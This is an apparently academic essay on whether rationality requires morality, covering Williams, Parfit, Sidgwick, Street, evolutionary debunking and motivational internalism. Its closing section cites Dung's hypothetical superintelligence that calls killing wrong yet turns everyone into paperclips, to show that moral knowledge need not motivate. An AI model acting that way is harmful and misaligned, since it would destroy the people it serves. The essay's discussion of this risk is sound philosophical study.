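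1. If something is a reason for Owen to enlist, he must be able to act on it.
2. He could act on it only by coming to believe that it is a reason, which would give him a new motive.
3. He would have to acquire that belief and motive by deliberating correctly, and not because his family's speeches had moved him.
4. But he has no existing motive from which correct deliberation could lead him there. If he did, the reason would be internal.
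5. So he has no such reason.

An objectivist should reject step 4, which assumes that correct deliberation has to start from a motive. Perhaps correct deliberation includes recognising what counts in favour of what, and anyone who recognised this would acquire the right motives whatever he wanted before. Sobel credits Korsgaard with a similar reply. We have to settle which principles belong to sound deliberation before we can ask what would motivate a sound deliberator, so Williams cannot exclude a principle just because it does not motivate some people.

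Objectivists still have to explain what mistake a person makes when he ignores an external reason. Williams was willing to call such a person cruel, selfish or imprudent. But he thought that also calling the person irrational was "bluff", and that irrationality is not usually what is wrong with an egoist.

Williams accepted that, on his view, a man who needs medicine has no internal reason to take it if he does not care about his health and sound deliberation would not make him care. This is an awkward consequence, but Williams added that we can seldom be sure that anyone is like this, since we usually suspect that at some level the person wants to be well. Parfit's argument relies on a case in which the man has no such desire.

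### The agony argument

Suppose a man knows that a kidney stone will put him in agony next week unless he takes a tablet today, and he does not care. Parfit's argument, applied to him, runs:

1. He has a reason to take the tablet.
2. If subjectivism is true, he has a reason to take it only if doing so would serve a desire that he has now, or would have now after informed deliberation.
3. He might have no such desire.
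4. So if subjectivism is true, he might have no reason to take the tablet.
5. So subjectivism is false.

Step 3 may look impossible, since a state that the man did not mind would not be agony. Parfit answers that the man may have no desire today to avoid the pain, even though he will desperately want it to stop when he feels it next week. Real people sometimes come close to this. Parfit observed that many believers in hell tried to stop sinning only when they fell ill and hell seemed near.

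Critics usually complain that subjectivism gives callous people no reason to be moral. Sobel points out that the agony argument improves on this complaint, because many subjectivists are willing to accept that a callous person might have no reason to be moral, but far fewer would accept that someone might have no reason to avoid agony.

Parfit's main objection in *Responses* (2017) does not depend on the existence of such strange people. He argued that even if everybody wanted to avoid future agony, subjectivists would have to say that remembering what it was like to be burnt or whipped gives nobody a reason to want to avoid it. Parfit thought that they had no good answer to "Why not?" He concluded that on their view nothing matters, in the sense that people care about things but have no reason to.

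A subjectivist can reply that desires give us reasons to act even if we have no reason to have those desires. In *On What Matters*, Parfit denied this and said that subjective theories are "built on sand". But he could not defend his denial by claiming that something provides reasons only if we have a reason for it. As Sobel notes, Parfit himself thought that people's dislikes of certain sensations give them reasons, even though they have no reason for those dislikes.

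### Future-Tuesday indifference

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, had already described a stranger indifference, that of a man who cares about his pleasures and pains in the usual way, except that he never cares about what will happen to him on a future Tuesday. He would choose an agonising operation next Tuesday over a much milder one on Wednesday. He knows that the pain will hurt just as much on a Tuesday and that he will be the one who feels it, and when Tuesday comes, he minds it as much as anyone would.

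This man seems irrational, but it is difficult to say why without appealing to object-given reasons. He has no false beliefs, and he chooses effective means to what he wants. Sobel reports Michael Smith's suggestion that the man draws an arbitrary distinction, which makes his desires less coherent and unified. Parfit replied that a distinction is arbitrary only if nothing gives us a reason to draw it. We have a reason to care less about a pain if it is milder, but not if it will come on a Tuesday. Both claims are about object-given reasons, so Parfit thought that subjectivists could not use them.

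Other attitudes to time are harder to judge. Podgorski (2025), in *Rationality and Time Bias*, notes that people often prefer their suffering to be in the past, and that it is surprisingly difficult to justify calling some attitudes to time rational and others irrational. A patient waking in hospital may hope that he had a long, painful operation yesterday rather than that he will have a short one this afternoon. Few people would call him irrational, although the operation he hopes for involves more pain. An objectivist who condemns indifference to Tuesdays should be able to explain why it matters whether a pain is past but not what day of the week it falls on.

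### Sobel's defence of subjectivism

Sobel accepts that the man with the kidney stone has a reason to take the tablet, but argues that subjectivists can agree. He proposes the Reasons Transfer Principle: if a person will later have a reason to get something, he has a reason now to help himself get it later. Next week the man will want the pain to stop, so he will have a reason to stop it. By the principle, he has a reason to take the tablet today. The man who ignores Tuesdays likewise has a reason to choose the milder operation. Both reasons come from what the men will later want.

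Parfit would say that subjectivists cannot appeal to this principle. In his terms, someone is procedurally rational if he deliberates properly, by imagining the effects of his choices, avoiding wishful thinking and assessing probabilities well. Substantive rationality requires the right desires as well. Parfit argued that subjectivists can appeal only to procedural rationality, which does not require the man to care about his own future.

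Sobel replies that subjectivists have always required desires to fit together in certain ways. For example, someone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water should prefer tea to water. The Reasons Transfer Principle is similar, because it does not tell people what to care about, only to pursue, over their whole lives, whatever they turn out to care about. If Parfit insists that this view is no longer subjectivism, Sobel will gladly give up the label, since the view still derives all reasons from attitudes that people have no reason to have.

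One objection is that if future desires count, past desires should too, yet a fifty-year-old has no reason to drive a fire engine just because he wanted to when he was five. Sobel answers that basic reasons could come only from desires for something at the time one has the desire. The man with the kidney stone will have such a desire next week, whereas the five-year-old wanted something for the distant future.

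Nagel's comparison raises the question of why the principle should not cover strangers too. Sobel answers much as the egoist did, that a person lasts through time, so her later concerns are hers and a stranger's are not. This answer will not persuade the spendthrift, but it is good enough for Sobel's main argument, which is that a subjectivist can consistently recommend prudence.

A harder case is that of a kind woman who learns that she will become cruel and want to torture people. Taken literally, the principle gives her a reason to help her future self torture them. Sobel admits that such cases need more discussion. Parfit can say that a desire to torture provides no reason at any time, which is an advantage of his view. But if Sobel can restrict the principle to exclude such cases, objectivists will have to argue directly that people have reasons to be moral whatever they want, which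 many subjectivists were already prepared to deny.

### Smith's attempt to define reasons

In *Parfit's Mistaken Metaethics*, Smith rejects Parfit's claim that the idea of a reason is indefinable. He thinks a reason to believe something is, roughly, evidence that it is true. Following Judith Jarvis Thomson, he extends this to other attitudes, so that a reason to trust someone is evidence that she is trustworthy, and a reason to want something is evidence that it is desirable. Smith defines the desirable as what a person would want if she were fully informed and rational.

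Smith then appeals to his account of the ideal agent, whose desires protect her own and other people's ability to reason and to get what they want. Agony undermines that ability, so she would want to avoid it. He concludes that everyone has a reason to want to avoid agony. Parfit assumed that this conclusion could not follow from a theory that starts from procedural rationality, but Smith argues that it may, even though it is not one of the theory's basic claims.

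Smith's argument gives a strange account of why agony is worth avoiding. A general anaesthetic, like agony, stops a patient from reasoning and pursuing her aims, so the argument seems to give her as much reason to avoid an hour of anaesthesia as an hour of agony. Parfit made a related point in reply to Markovits, who also appeals to coherence. He wrote that we have reason to want to avoid agony because we would be having sensations we intensely dislike, not because this desire would make our other desires more coherent.

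Parfit also denied that desires can conflict in the way beliefs can. Two contradictory beliefs cannot both be true, so at least one is mistaken. But someone who wants to save one person's life and another person's sight but cannot do both need not give up either desire.

Parfit could answer Smith's definition with another of his replies to Markovits, which separates what makes something a reason from what it is to be one. The Sun's brightness makes the Moon shine, but being bright is not the same as making the Moon shine. Similarly, evidence may give people reasons to believe things without that being what "reason" means.

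### Street's coherent eccentrics

Sharon Street accepts the conclusion that Parfit found incredible. According to her definition of constructivism about reasons, which Guardo quotes in *Constructivism, Intersubjectivity, Provability, and Triviality*, a fact is a reason for a person to do something if the person's judgement that it is a reason survives scrutiny from the standpoint of their other judgements about reasons. *A Critique of Metaethical Constructivism* (Greif, 2025) explains that the theory is meant to avoid substantive assumptions about what matters while still allowing people to be mistaken about their own reasons. For example, a person might overlook that one of their aims will defeat another they care about more.

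But a person whose values survived all such scrutiny would not be mistaken, however horrible those values were. Street's examples include someone devoted to counting blades of grass and an ideally coherent Caligula who values torture. Unlike the real Roman emperor, who may have been confused or ignorant, this Caligula knows exactly what his victims feel, has thought everything through, and still wants to torture them.

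Street also defends the man who ignores Tuesdays. In *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell describes her two versions of the story. In one, the man's preferences change at midnight, so on Monday he plans an agonising operation for Tuesday, and on Tuesday he will do anything to escape it. He is almost like two people fighting over one body. His plan seems wrong, perhaps because of how the first person treats the second.

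In the other version, the man, whom Street calls Indy, is still indifferent when Tuesday comes. He feels detached from his pain, like a Buddhist monk on hot coals, so he doesn't suffer from it in the ordinary way. Scheduling his operations for Tuesdays then seems quite sensible.

Chappell objects that Indy is not really responding to the day of the week. If he were locked in a dungeon without a calendar, he could tell that it was Tuesday by noticing that pain had stopped bothering him. Chappell therefore asks us to imagine a man who would suffer as much on a Tuesday as on any other day if he did not know what day it was. A machine can give him one of two experiences:

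- On Tuesday, it convinces him that it is Wednesday and then makes him suffer intensely.
- On Wednesday, it makes him suffer moderately.

A man who is truly indifferent to suffering on future Tuesdays will choose the first option. If Indy does so, Chappell thinks he is as irrational as Parfit said. If Indy chooses the second, he cares about suffering on Tuesdays after all.

Chappell is right that Indy is a poor test of the original example. But his argument against the man who chooses intense suffering rests on our sense that the choice is irrational. Street can agree that the choice is baffling and still ask what mistake the man has made. When he chooses, he knows how both experiences would feel and which one he prefers. The machine later gives him a false belief about the date, but he knew it would when he chose.

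### The evolutionary explanation

Parfit starts from the conviction that agony gives people reasons, whatever they want. In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006), Street argued that evolution casts doubt on such convictions if they are meant to describe truths independent of anyone's attitudes. Animals that avoided injury and looked after their young left more descendants, so natural selection would have pushed people towards valuing these things whether or not such truths existed.

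An objectivist can say that these evolutionary pressures had nothing to do with the truth about reasons, but then it would be a remarkable coincidence if they had led people to that truth. Or he can say that our ancestors survived because they could recognise reasons. Street thinks a better explanation is that people who cared about avoiding injury survived because they avoided it, whether or not they had a reason to.

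Street compares having true values to winning a lottery. Many sets of values are coherent, and if the truth about reasons is independent of all of them, she thinks "we are probably among the unlucky ones", like the ideally coherent Caligula. In *Moral Lottery* (2011), Chappell replies that lottery tickets have equal chances of winning because of how the draw works, and that nothing comparable forces us to think that torture is as likely to be good as bad.

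Chappell also thinks that Parfit conceded too much to sceptics. *Knowing What Matters (draft)* (2011) argues that Parfit accepted the first step of their argument from the causes of our normative beliefs, then relied on a distinction that could not protect his view. In *On Parfit on Knowing What Matters* (2018), Chappell suggests two other replies. The first is that people can test some of their normative beliefs against the rest, but cannot sensibly doubt all of them at once. The second is that perhaps what matters is whether a whole system of beliefs fits the facts, rather than whether someone can defend it without relying on any of those beliefs.

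These replies may entitle people to keep believing that agony gives them reasons. But an ideally coherent Caligula could use the same replies. He could test his belief in the value of torture against his other values, and deny that kindness is as likely to be good as torture is. An objectivist will say that Caligula's beliefs are false, and they may be, but saying so doesn't help anyone find out which of them is right.

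On Parfit's account, people in agony feel a sensation and an intense dislike of it, and this dislike is neither rational nor irrational. They need a further belief to conclude that the dislike gives them reason to act a week in advance to prevent the sensation. Agony may seem special because people can feel how bad it is, but feeling the pain does not establish that belief, however obvious it seems.

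### What sort of mistake the indifferent man makes

If Parfit is right, the man with the kidney stone has a decisive reason to take the tablet, and he is substantively irrational because he does not respond to that reason. He may still be reasoning well in every other sense, with true beliefs, consistent desires and a very good understanding of how to get what he wants. Parfit held that someone can be procedurally rational whatever he cares about, except perhaps that he must have a few desires without which nobody could be an agent.

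For this reason, more procedural deliberation might never change the man's mind. He already knows that the stone will be agonising, so telling him this gives him no new information. He would have to start treating that fact as a reason. Objectivism implies that he should do this, but he may never do it.

Parfit could say that failing to recognise a reason is bad reasoning. Williams and Street would answer that he is using "reasoning" more broadly than they do. That part of the dispute is verbal, but Parfit also disagrees with them about whether there is any independent reason for the man to recognise.

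The sensible knave already wants to avoid his own agony and would take the tablet. To show that he should not steal, an objectivist would have to argue that his victims' losses give *him* a reason not to, and that this reason outweighs his profit. An objectivist can use Parfit's argument about agony against a knave who says that there are no reasons without desires. But a knave could accept that his own future pain gives him reasons regardless of what he wants, and still deny that anyone else's pain gives him any.

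## Whether reason ranks everyone's good above one's own

Even if objectivism about reasons is true, a person's reasons might all concern his own good. Henry Sidgwick (1838–1900), a Cambridge philosopher, asked whether an entirely selfish person makes a mistake. He came to think that reason requires each of us to pursue everyone's good, but he was just as convinced that it is irrational to sacrifice one's own.

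### Sidgwick's axioms

In the final edition of *The Methods of Ethics*, Sidgwick (1907) looked for moral principles as certain as the axioms of mathematics. He required an axiom to be clear and precise, self-evident on reflection, consistent with other truths, and supported by a consensus of experts. "I ought to keep my promises" fails, because people disagree about promises to the dead and promises obtained by fraud. He thought that three principles pass:

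- Justice: if it would be wrong for B to treat A in some way, it is wrong for A to treat B that way, unless they or their circumstances differ in some relevant respect. It is not enough that they are different people.
- Prudence: a person should not prefer a smaller good now to a greater good later just because it comes sooner.
- Benevolence: a person should care about anyone else's good as much as her own, unless it is smaller or she is less certain of achieving it.

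The axiom of justice is a form of universalizability, which the rational egoist already accepts. Sidgwick derived the axiom of benevolence from two further claims:

1. From "the point of view (if I may say so) of the Universe", one person's good matters no more than another's.
2. A rational being ought to aim at good generally, and not merely at one part of it.

He compared this with prudence. A person's good consists of what she enjoys at different times, and universal good consists of what different people enjoy. Someone who cares only about this year, or only about herself, mistakes a part for the whole.

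The argument depends mainly on the second claim, that one ought to choose as an impartial spectator would. An egoist can deny this while agreeing that such a spectator would not favour him.

### The dualism of practical reason

If an egoist defends himself by saying that nature designed him to seek his own happiness, he implies that his happiness is good from the point of view of the Universe. Sidgwick can then answer that an equal amount of anyone else's happiness is just as good. But Sidgwick saw that he had no argument against an egoist who says only that he ought to pursue his own happiness. One could still show this egoist that honesty would make him happier, but he would then value honesty only as a means.

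In "Hedonism", a chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903), G. E. Moore argued that nothing can be good for one person only. If the egoist's happiness is good, it is simply good, and everyone has reason to promote it. The egoist can reply by dropping the word "good" and saying that each person has reason to pursue his own happiness. Moore would then have to show that reasons can't be agent-relative, which Nagel later tried and failed to do.

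Sidgwick took the egoist's position seriously. He wrote that the distinction between one individual and another is "real and fundamental", and that each person is concerned with her own life in a way she is not concerned with others' lives. He saw no way to prove that this difference should not determine her ultimate aim.

Sidgwick was also convinced that it is irrational to sacrifice one's own happiness to any other end, and this conviction conflicts with benevolence. His axiom of prudence, which requires equal concern for all times, does not, because a perfectly benevolent person can also have that concern. He called the relation between egoism and benevolence "the profoundest problem of Ethics", and his view that both are rational is known as the dualism of practical reason.

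### The engineer and the sluice gate

Suppose an engineer is driving home through a flood. She can save five strangers asleep in a cabin by closing a sluice gate, but she will drown doing it. Each of the six would have thirty good years ahead if they survived. If she drives on, nobody will ever know that she could have helped, and she will soon stop thinking about it.

Egoism requires her to drive on, since she would lose thirty years of life by closing the gate and get nothing back, while benevolence requires her to close it, because the strangers would gain 150 years between them. Benevolence would require the same sacrifice for a single stranger with thirty-one years to live. The axiom of justice does not settle which she should do, because it requires only that she judge anyone else in her position as she judges herself.

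Sidgwick looked for a way to reconcile the two principles. He thought most people would be happier if they cared more about others, but that sympathy would not always make a sacrifice worthwhile. Few people would find the rest of their lives worthless because some strangers had died. Sympathy is also strongest towards a few people, so if the engineer's grandchildren depend on her, her love for them pulls her away from the gate.

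A God who rewarded benevolence would remove the conflict between duty and self-interest, as would an impersonal law like the one Sidgwick found in Buddhism. But he had no intuition that either exists. He wondered whether we might assume that the two always coincide, because our practical reasoning would otherwise contradict itself. He suggested that we may already accept some assumptions about nature on no better grounds, but he left that question to general philosophy.

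Without such an assumption, Sidgwick concluded, practical reason is "divided against itself" when duty and self-interest conflict, and the choice depends on other impulses. He did believe that reason requires benevolence, but on his view the engineer violates a requirement of reason whether she closes the gate or drives on. Reason clearly supports the moral choice only when that choice is also in her interest, and then a selfish person would do the same thing.

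### Parfit on partial and impartial reasons

Parfit, in *On What Matters*, thought that Sidgwick was close to the truth. On his view, the engineer has impartial reasons to care about anyone's well-being, and partial reasons to care especially about herself and the people close to her. She can weigh these reasons against each other from her own point of view, without needing a third, neutral one, though only very roughly. When what is best for her or her family conflicts with what is impartially best, she often has sufficient reason to do either.

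Rough comparability differs from an exact tie, in which any small improvement to one option would make it better than the other. If it is rational for the engineer to do either when five strangers are in danger, it is probably still rational for her to do either when there are six. Choosing between two very different careers is often like this, since a slightly higher salary in one need not settle the choice.

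The comparison is still precise enough to rule some choices out. Suppose that the engineer can close the gate safely, but will get soaked and miss her dinner:

| | She would drown | She would only get soaked |
|---|---|---|
| **Egoism** | Drive on | Drive on, unless guilt would cost her more than the soaking |
| **Benevolence** | Close the gate | Close the gate |
| **Sidgwick's dualism** | Two conflicting requirements | Two conflicting requirements, unless helping is also best for her |
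| **Parfit's view** | Either is rational | Close the gate |

Parfit also had an argument against egoism that fits this view. In *Parfit's Ethics*, Chappell discusses Parfit's example of a man who chooses a painful death to save several people. The man knows that this is worse for him and that he would have felt no remorse for refusing. Egoists have to call him irrational, although he is well informed, thinks clearly and does what he most wants. Chappell reports that philosophers now overwhelmingly reject rational egoism. But the example shows only that the sacrifice is rational, and refusing might be rational too.

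If Parfit is right, a rational person must have a modest moral end. She has to give strangers' lives some weight for their own sake, and she cannot rationally let five people die to keep her coat dry. But rationality does not require her to do everything that morality may demand. If morality requires the engineer to drown, she can rationally refuse, even though refusing would be wrong.

One could avoid this result by supposing that morality is less demanding. Parfit revised moral principles to bring them closer to what people have reason to do. He arrived at a formula under which people should follow the principles that each person could rationally choose for everybody to accept. *Sufficient Reasons to Act Wrongly* argues that in some important cases this formula still conflicts with what his own view implies about reasons.

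On Parfit's view, a bookkeeper who ruins hundreds of pensioners to buy a yacht seems plainly irrational. Hume's knave is harder to criticise, because he picks thefts that do no noticeable damage. The impartial reasons against such a theft are weak, so an objectivist would need some other reason, such as one against stealing itself.

### The attempt to break the tie with evolution

Two utilitarian philosophers, Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer (2012), argued in *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason* that Sidgwick's dualism "can be resolved in favor of impartiality". They were replying to Street's argument that evolution casts doubt on all beliefs about objective value. They thought that it casts doubt on egoism but not on benevolence. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

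1. If people find a principle obvious only because of a process that does not track the truth, its obviousness is not evidence for it.
2. Natural selection would have led people to favour themselves and their relatives, whether or not they had reason to.
3. It would not have led them to accept the axiom of benevolence, since people who acted on it would sacrifice themselves and their children whenever strangers stood to gain more.
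4. People could have discovered that axiom through their general ability to reason, which evolved because it was useful in other ways.
5. So the obviousness of benevolence still counts as evidence, and the obviousness of egoism does not.

Even if this argument works, it does not prove that egoism is false. Kahane (2014) points out in *Evolution and Impartiality* that an argument about where a belief came from can only remove someone's justification for holding it. That would be enough to break Sidgwick's tie, because his only support for egoism was its apparent self-evidence.

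### Whether evolution explains egoism

Evolution favours leaving descendants, which can conflict with looking after oneself. Hooker (2016), in *Wrongness, Evolutionary Debunking, Public Rules*, imagines Jack, who is too old to have more children and can help his elderly mother, his 33-year-old daughter or himself. Egoism requires him to help himself, but natural selection would favour helping his daughter, who can still pass on his genes. Kahane adds that pure egoists would have done badly in the small, close communities of our ancestors, so evolution may instead explain why most people reject egoism.

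De Lazari-Radek and Singer reply that the two ways of living overlap. A long life, wealth and status are good for a person and for her children's prospects, and most people's lives go better when their children flourish. This overlap explains much self-interested behaviour, but not the belief that other people's good gives a person no reason to act.

Evolution explains much more easily why people give *extra* weight to themselves and their families. This extra weight is closer to Parfit's partial reasons than to egoism, and de Lazari-Radek and Singer want to discredit some of it as well. If they succeeded, the engineer could no longer cite the special importance her own life seems to have for her. They therefore need their argument to work against partiality in general, which many people find obviously justified even after careful thought.

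### Whether benevolence survives the same test

The belief in universal benevolence might have unreliable causes too. Hooker suggests it could have spread through its association with the idea of a perfectly impartial and benevolent god. Cofnas (2020) devotes a chapter of a doctoral thesis to how the principle could have arisen in a way that would debunk it. A merely possible explanation is weak evidence, but premise 4 is also only a possible explanation of how people came to accept the axiom.

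De Lazari-Radek and Singer also appeal to agreement among thinkers in the Jewish, Christian, Confucian, Buddhist and Hindu traditions. In an article with the same title as theirs, *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, Crisp (2025) answers that these traditions mostly base duties on roles and reciprocity, which is far from Sidgwick's axiom. An egoist could add that many of these traditions treat some self-love as reasonable.

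Kahane's main objection is that the axiom of benevolence is useless by itself. It requires the engineer to count everyone's good equally, but doesn't specify what is good for anyone. To get guidance from it, she needs further beliefs, such as that suffering is bad. Evolution explains this belief at least as well as it explains partiality, since Street's account of why people value avoiding injury also applies to it. So by premise 1, the belief's obviousness is no evidence for it. The theories of the good life most likely to survive this objection would be ones that evolution would not have favoured, such as the theory that a good life is one of celibate communion with God.

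De Lazari-Radek and Singer could say that careful reflection independently confirms that suffering is bad, but defenders of partiality can say that reflection confirms their view too. Kahane notes that if reflection alone could show that the defenders of partiality are wrong, there would be no need to bring in evolution. *Human altruism, evolution and moral philosophy* similarly objects that whatever protects benevolence from the evolutionary argument can also protect common-sense morality.

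A more promising reply is that people know suffering is bad by feeling it, which would protect this belief without protecting partiality. Kahane answers that being aware of a pain is different from being aware that it is bad. Even if he is wrong, the engineer feels only her own pain. Her experience could show her that pain is bad for whoever has it, which an egoist already believes.

### Other grounds for choosing between them

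Crisp once defended something like Sidgwick's dualism. He still thinks egoism resists the evolutionary argument at least as well as benevolence does. Nobody doubts that 7 + 5 = 12 just because arithmetic is useful for survival, and an egoist can say the same about the principle of self-interest.

Crisp now doubts that principle for other reasons. If two acts would cause the same injustice and differ only in how much happiness they produce, he thinks no reasonable person could deny that there is a reason to choose the happier outcome. He is less sure that there is a reason to prefer an outcome merely because *he* does better in it and an innocent person does worse. He imagines visiting one planet whose inhabitants waste happiness for no reason, and another whose inhabitants give no special weight to themselves. The wasteful inhabitants seem to him more open to the charge of irrationality.

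This is a good reason to think that complete unselfishness is rational, but it does not show that selfishness is irrational. To show that, the argument would need a third planet whose inhabitants put themselves first and are clearly making a mistake. Crisp does not claim to have settled the matter. He thinks philosophers should suspend judgement when they disagree with others who are equally competent.

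His other doubt is about the great importance egoism gives to whether a future experience will be *mine*. Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* that a person's continued existence consists only in connections between experiences, such as memories and intentions. Crisp notes that an egoist can accept this and still aim to make his own series of experiences as good as possible.

Crisp has become more sympathetic to a Buddhist view on which there is no lasting self, only moments of consciousness. Egoism would then make little sense, because nobody would have a long-term good to pursue. A world with less suffering could still be better. But Crisp thinks that talk of actions and reasons would also tend to disappear, and then nobody, including the engineer at the gate, would have a reason to bring that better world about.

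## Whether judging an act right moves a rational agent to do it

A knave might follow one of these arguments, agree that cheating is wrong, and cheat anyway. We can predict that he won't cheat only if we also assume that accepting the conclusion gives him a motive to be honest, and that this motive is stronger than his motives for cheating.

Motivational internalism holds that sincerely judging an act right necessarily brings some motivation to do it. Motivational externalism denies that the connection is necessary and holds that whether a moral judgement moves someone depends on other facts about her, especially what she wants. Williams's thesis about internal reasons has a similar name, but it concerns which reasons a person has, not what happens when she makes a judgement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats it as quite a different issue.

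### What each view predicts about a lie

Suppose a car dealer knows that a van's gearbox is about to fail. A buyer asks about it, and a lie would earn the dealer an extra £2,000. She has thought it over and concluded that lying would be wrong.

Björklund, Björnsson and colleagues (2011), in *Recent Work on Motivational Internalism*, distinguish the main versions of internalism. Strong internalism, which they call simple internalism, holds that anyone who judges that she morally ought to do something is at least somewhat motivated to do it, whatever state she is in. Conditional internalism limits this claim to people who meet some condition, such as being practically rational or psychologically normal. Defeasible internalism holds that a moral judgement normally brings motivation, but that states such as depression or exhaustion can prevent it.

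| View | The dealer's motivation to tell the truth | What follows if she has none |
|---|---|---|
| **Strong internalism** | She must have some | She does not really judge the lie wrong |
| **Conditional internalism (practically rational)** | She has some if she is practically rational | She is not practically rational, or does not really judge the lie wrong |
| **Conditional internalism (psychologically normal)** | She has some if she is psychologically normal | She is not psychologically normal, or does not really judge the lie wrong |
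| **Defeasible internalism** | She has some unless something defeats it | Something has defeated it, or she does not really judge the lie wrong |
| **Externalism** | She has some if she also has a suitable desire, such as a desire to be honest | She may judge the lie wrong and not care |

None of these views implies that she will tell the truth. If she dislikes lying enough to give up £50 to avoid it, she satisfies even strong internalism, but she will still lie for £2,000. To predict honesty, we would need the stronger view that moral motives always outweigh other motives. The philosopher J. L. Mackie found this view in Plato, who thought that philosopher-kings could safely hold unchecked power because knowledge of the Good would override their other inclinations. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006), contemporary philosophers seem to agree in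 rejecting this view.

### Why a belief might not be enough

A derivation of morality from rationality ends in a belief, such as a dealer's belief that lying to a buyer is wrong. The Humean theory of motivation holds that a belief can move someone to act only in combination with a desire. On this theory, the dealer's belief will move her to be honest only if she also wants something that honesty would achieve, such as doing right or keeping her good name.

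One argument for the theory is that beliefs and desires relate to the world in opposite ways. If the dealer learns that the gearbox is sound, she ought to give up her belief that it is failing. But if she wishes it were sound, she need not stop wishing when she learns that it is failing. It seems to follow that no single state can be both a belief and a desire. The philosopher Margaret Little replies that a state could be a belief about one thing and a desire about another. For example, the dealer's state might be both a belief that the buyer ought to hear the truth and a desire that he hear it.

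Many opponents of the Humean theory accept that a desire comes before every normal action. In *Moral judgment and motivation*, May (2012) explains that the crucial question is whether the desire must also come before the moral belief. Nagel thought it need not, since recognising a reason can produce a new desire.

If strong internalism and the Humean theory are both true, moral judgements cannot be beliefs, because they always come with motivation and beliefs alone never provide any. Non-cognitivists accept this and hold that moral judgements express desires or similar attitudes. On their view, a dealer who judges lying wrong is already against lying to some extent. This does not help anyone who wants to derive morality from reason. The derivation would have to give this attitude to a dealer who lacked it, and the Humean theory makes it hard to see how reasoning alone could do that.

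### The rationalist reply

Korsgaard (1986), in *Skepticism about practical reason*, separates two doubts about practical reason. The first is whether reason can guide our choices beyond helping us find means to our ends. The second is whether reason could move us even if it offered such guidance. She argues that the second doubt gives no independent reason for skepticism.

In *Practical Reason and Motivational Scepticism*, Russell sets out Korsgaard's argument that reasons must be capable of motivating people insofar as they are rational, but people are not always rational. Rage, grief or illness can stop someone from acting even on an ordinary means-end reason. A patient may want to recover, know that the pills beside her bed will cure her, and still not take them. Korsgaard calls this "true irrationality". Nobody would conclude that the patient has no reason to take the pills, so a dealer's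 indifference to honesty does not show that she has no reason to be honest.

Korsgaard also compares acting with believing. A rational person who follows a sound argument believes its conclusion, and we need no special psychological mechanism to explain why. Korsgaard thinks the same is true when a rational person acts on reasons. Russell objects that this describes what a rational agent is like without explaining how reason moves her. If something flammable fails to catch fire, we may find that it was damp, but we can still ask how flames make dry things burn. Russell's question is fair, though a Kantian could ask Humeans how desires move people, and they may not have a much deeper answer.

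Korsgaard's reply defends the existence of moral reasons well, but it does less to predict behaviour. She points out that we can imagine a being that works out how to achieve its ends but is not moved to act on its conclusions. Such a being would achieve very little, so anyone who regularly gets what she wants must be moved by reasoning about means. But a dealer could get what she wants throughout a long career without ever being moved by a moral conclusion. Her success is therefore good evidence that she responds to reasoning about means, but no evidence that she responds to moral reasoning.

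### The amoralist

Suppose the dealer can explain well why lying is wrong and gives other people excellent moral advice, yet lies to the buyer without any reluctance. She is an amoralist, someone who uses moral language competently but is unmoved by it. Externalists think such people are clearly possible, and therefore that strong internalism is false.

Internalists usually answer that she is not really making a moral judgement. R. M. Hare suggested that such people use moral words in an "inverted commas" sense. When the dealer calls the lie wrong, she means only that other people call it "wrong". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an unrepentant criminal who pretends to be sorry and calls his crime "wrong" in court to get a shorter sentence. Other internalists say that the amoralist has never fully grasped moral concepts.

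These answers fit the criminal, who is insincere, but not someone who used to care. The encyclopedia describes a woman who has worked for twenty years to help the sick and poor because she thinks she ought to. She decides she has done enough and loses all motivation to continue, yet still thinks she ought to. It is hard to believe that she stopped understanding the word "ought", or began using it in a different sense, when she lost her motivation.

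Deferred internalism allows for her, because it requires only that a moral judgement be suitably connected to others that do motivate, such as the person's own earlier judgements or those of her community. But the community version also allows the dealer to judge the lie wrong without being moved, as long as her neighbours care about honesty, so it gives us no reason to expect that *she* will be motivated.

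Michael Smith argues for internalism mainly from how reliably people's motivation changes when their moral judgement does. If Jones has been protesting outside an abortion clinic and becomes convinced that abortion is permissible, we expect her to stop. Smith thinks externalists can explain this only by supposing that she has a general desire to do whatever is right. He calls caring only about doing right a "fetish", because good people care directly about things like justice and their families' welfare. Externalists reply that a good person can care about doing right and also care about these things directly. Smith's argument concerns people who are good and strong-willed, so we can infer little from it about how a bad person would respond to a change of mind.

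Ordinary opinion does not settle the matter. Strandberg and Björklund's *Is Moral Internalism Supported by Folk Intuitions?* found that laypeople's intuitions give "surprisingly little support" to the best-known versions of internalism. But in a study cited by the philosopher Jesse Prinz, people considered a marijuana smoker who called smoking it wrong but felt no guilt and did not disapprove of others who smoked it. Most concluded that he did not really think it was wrong.

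### Dung's argument about scope

Philosophers are divided too. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey of professional philosophers, about 41% of metaethicists, who study the nature of morality, accepted or leaned towards internalism, 45% accepted or leaned towards externalism, and 17% gave some other answer (Dung 2024, *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*). Respondents could choose more than one answer. Among all respondents, 41% favoured internalism and 39% externalism (PhilPapers 2020, *Moral motivation*). The question did not distinguish between versions of internalism, so these figures do not show how many philosophers accept the strong version.

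Dung argues that internalism is a claim about what counts as a moral judgement, not about what moral judgements are likely to cause. Dung therefore thinks it is a misunderstanding to infer from strong internalism that an agent that knows right from wrong must have some motive to do right. That inference is why it may seem to matter a great deal whether internalism is true.

Dung imagines a superintelligence, an intellect far better than the best humans in practically every field. It states that killing is wrong and then, without hesitation, turns everyone into paperclips. Strong internalism allows for this and implies only that the superintelligence did not sincerely judge that killing is wrong, which Dung says is "not comforting."

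Björklund and colleagues report an analogy from the philosopher Jon Tresan. Every planet necessarily orbits a star, because we do not call something a planet unless it does, not because planets have a special nature that keeps them in orbit. Similarly, if we refuse to call something a moral judgement unless motivation comes with it, we need to know whether the dealer is motivated before we can say that she judges the lie wrong, so we cannot use her judgement to predict her motivation.

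In *Meta-ethics and AI*, Lu (2026) proposes that an AI system has an ethics of its own only if, among other things, it can work out moral principles for itself and intends to act on them. This may be a sensible way to use the phrase, but it similarly gives no reason to expect that a system that can work out moral principles will also intend to act on them.

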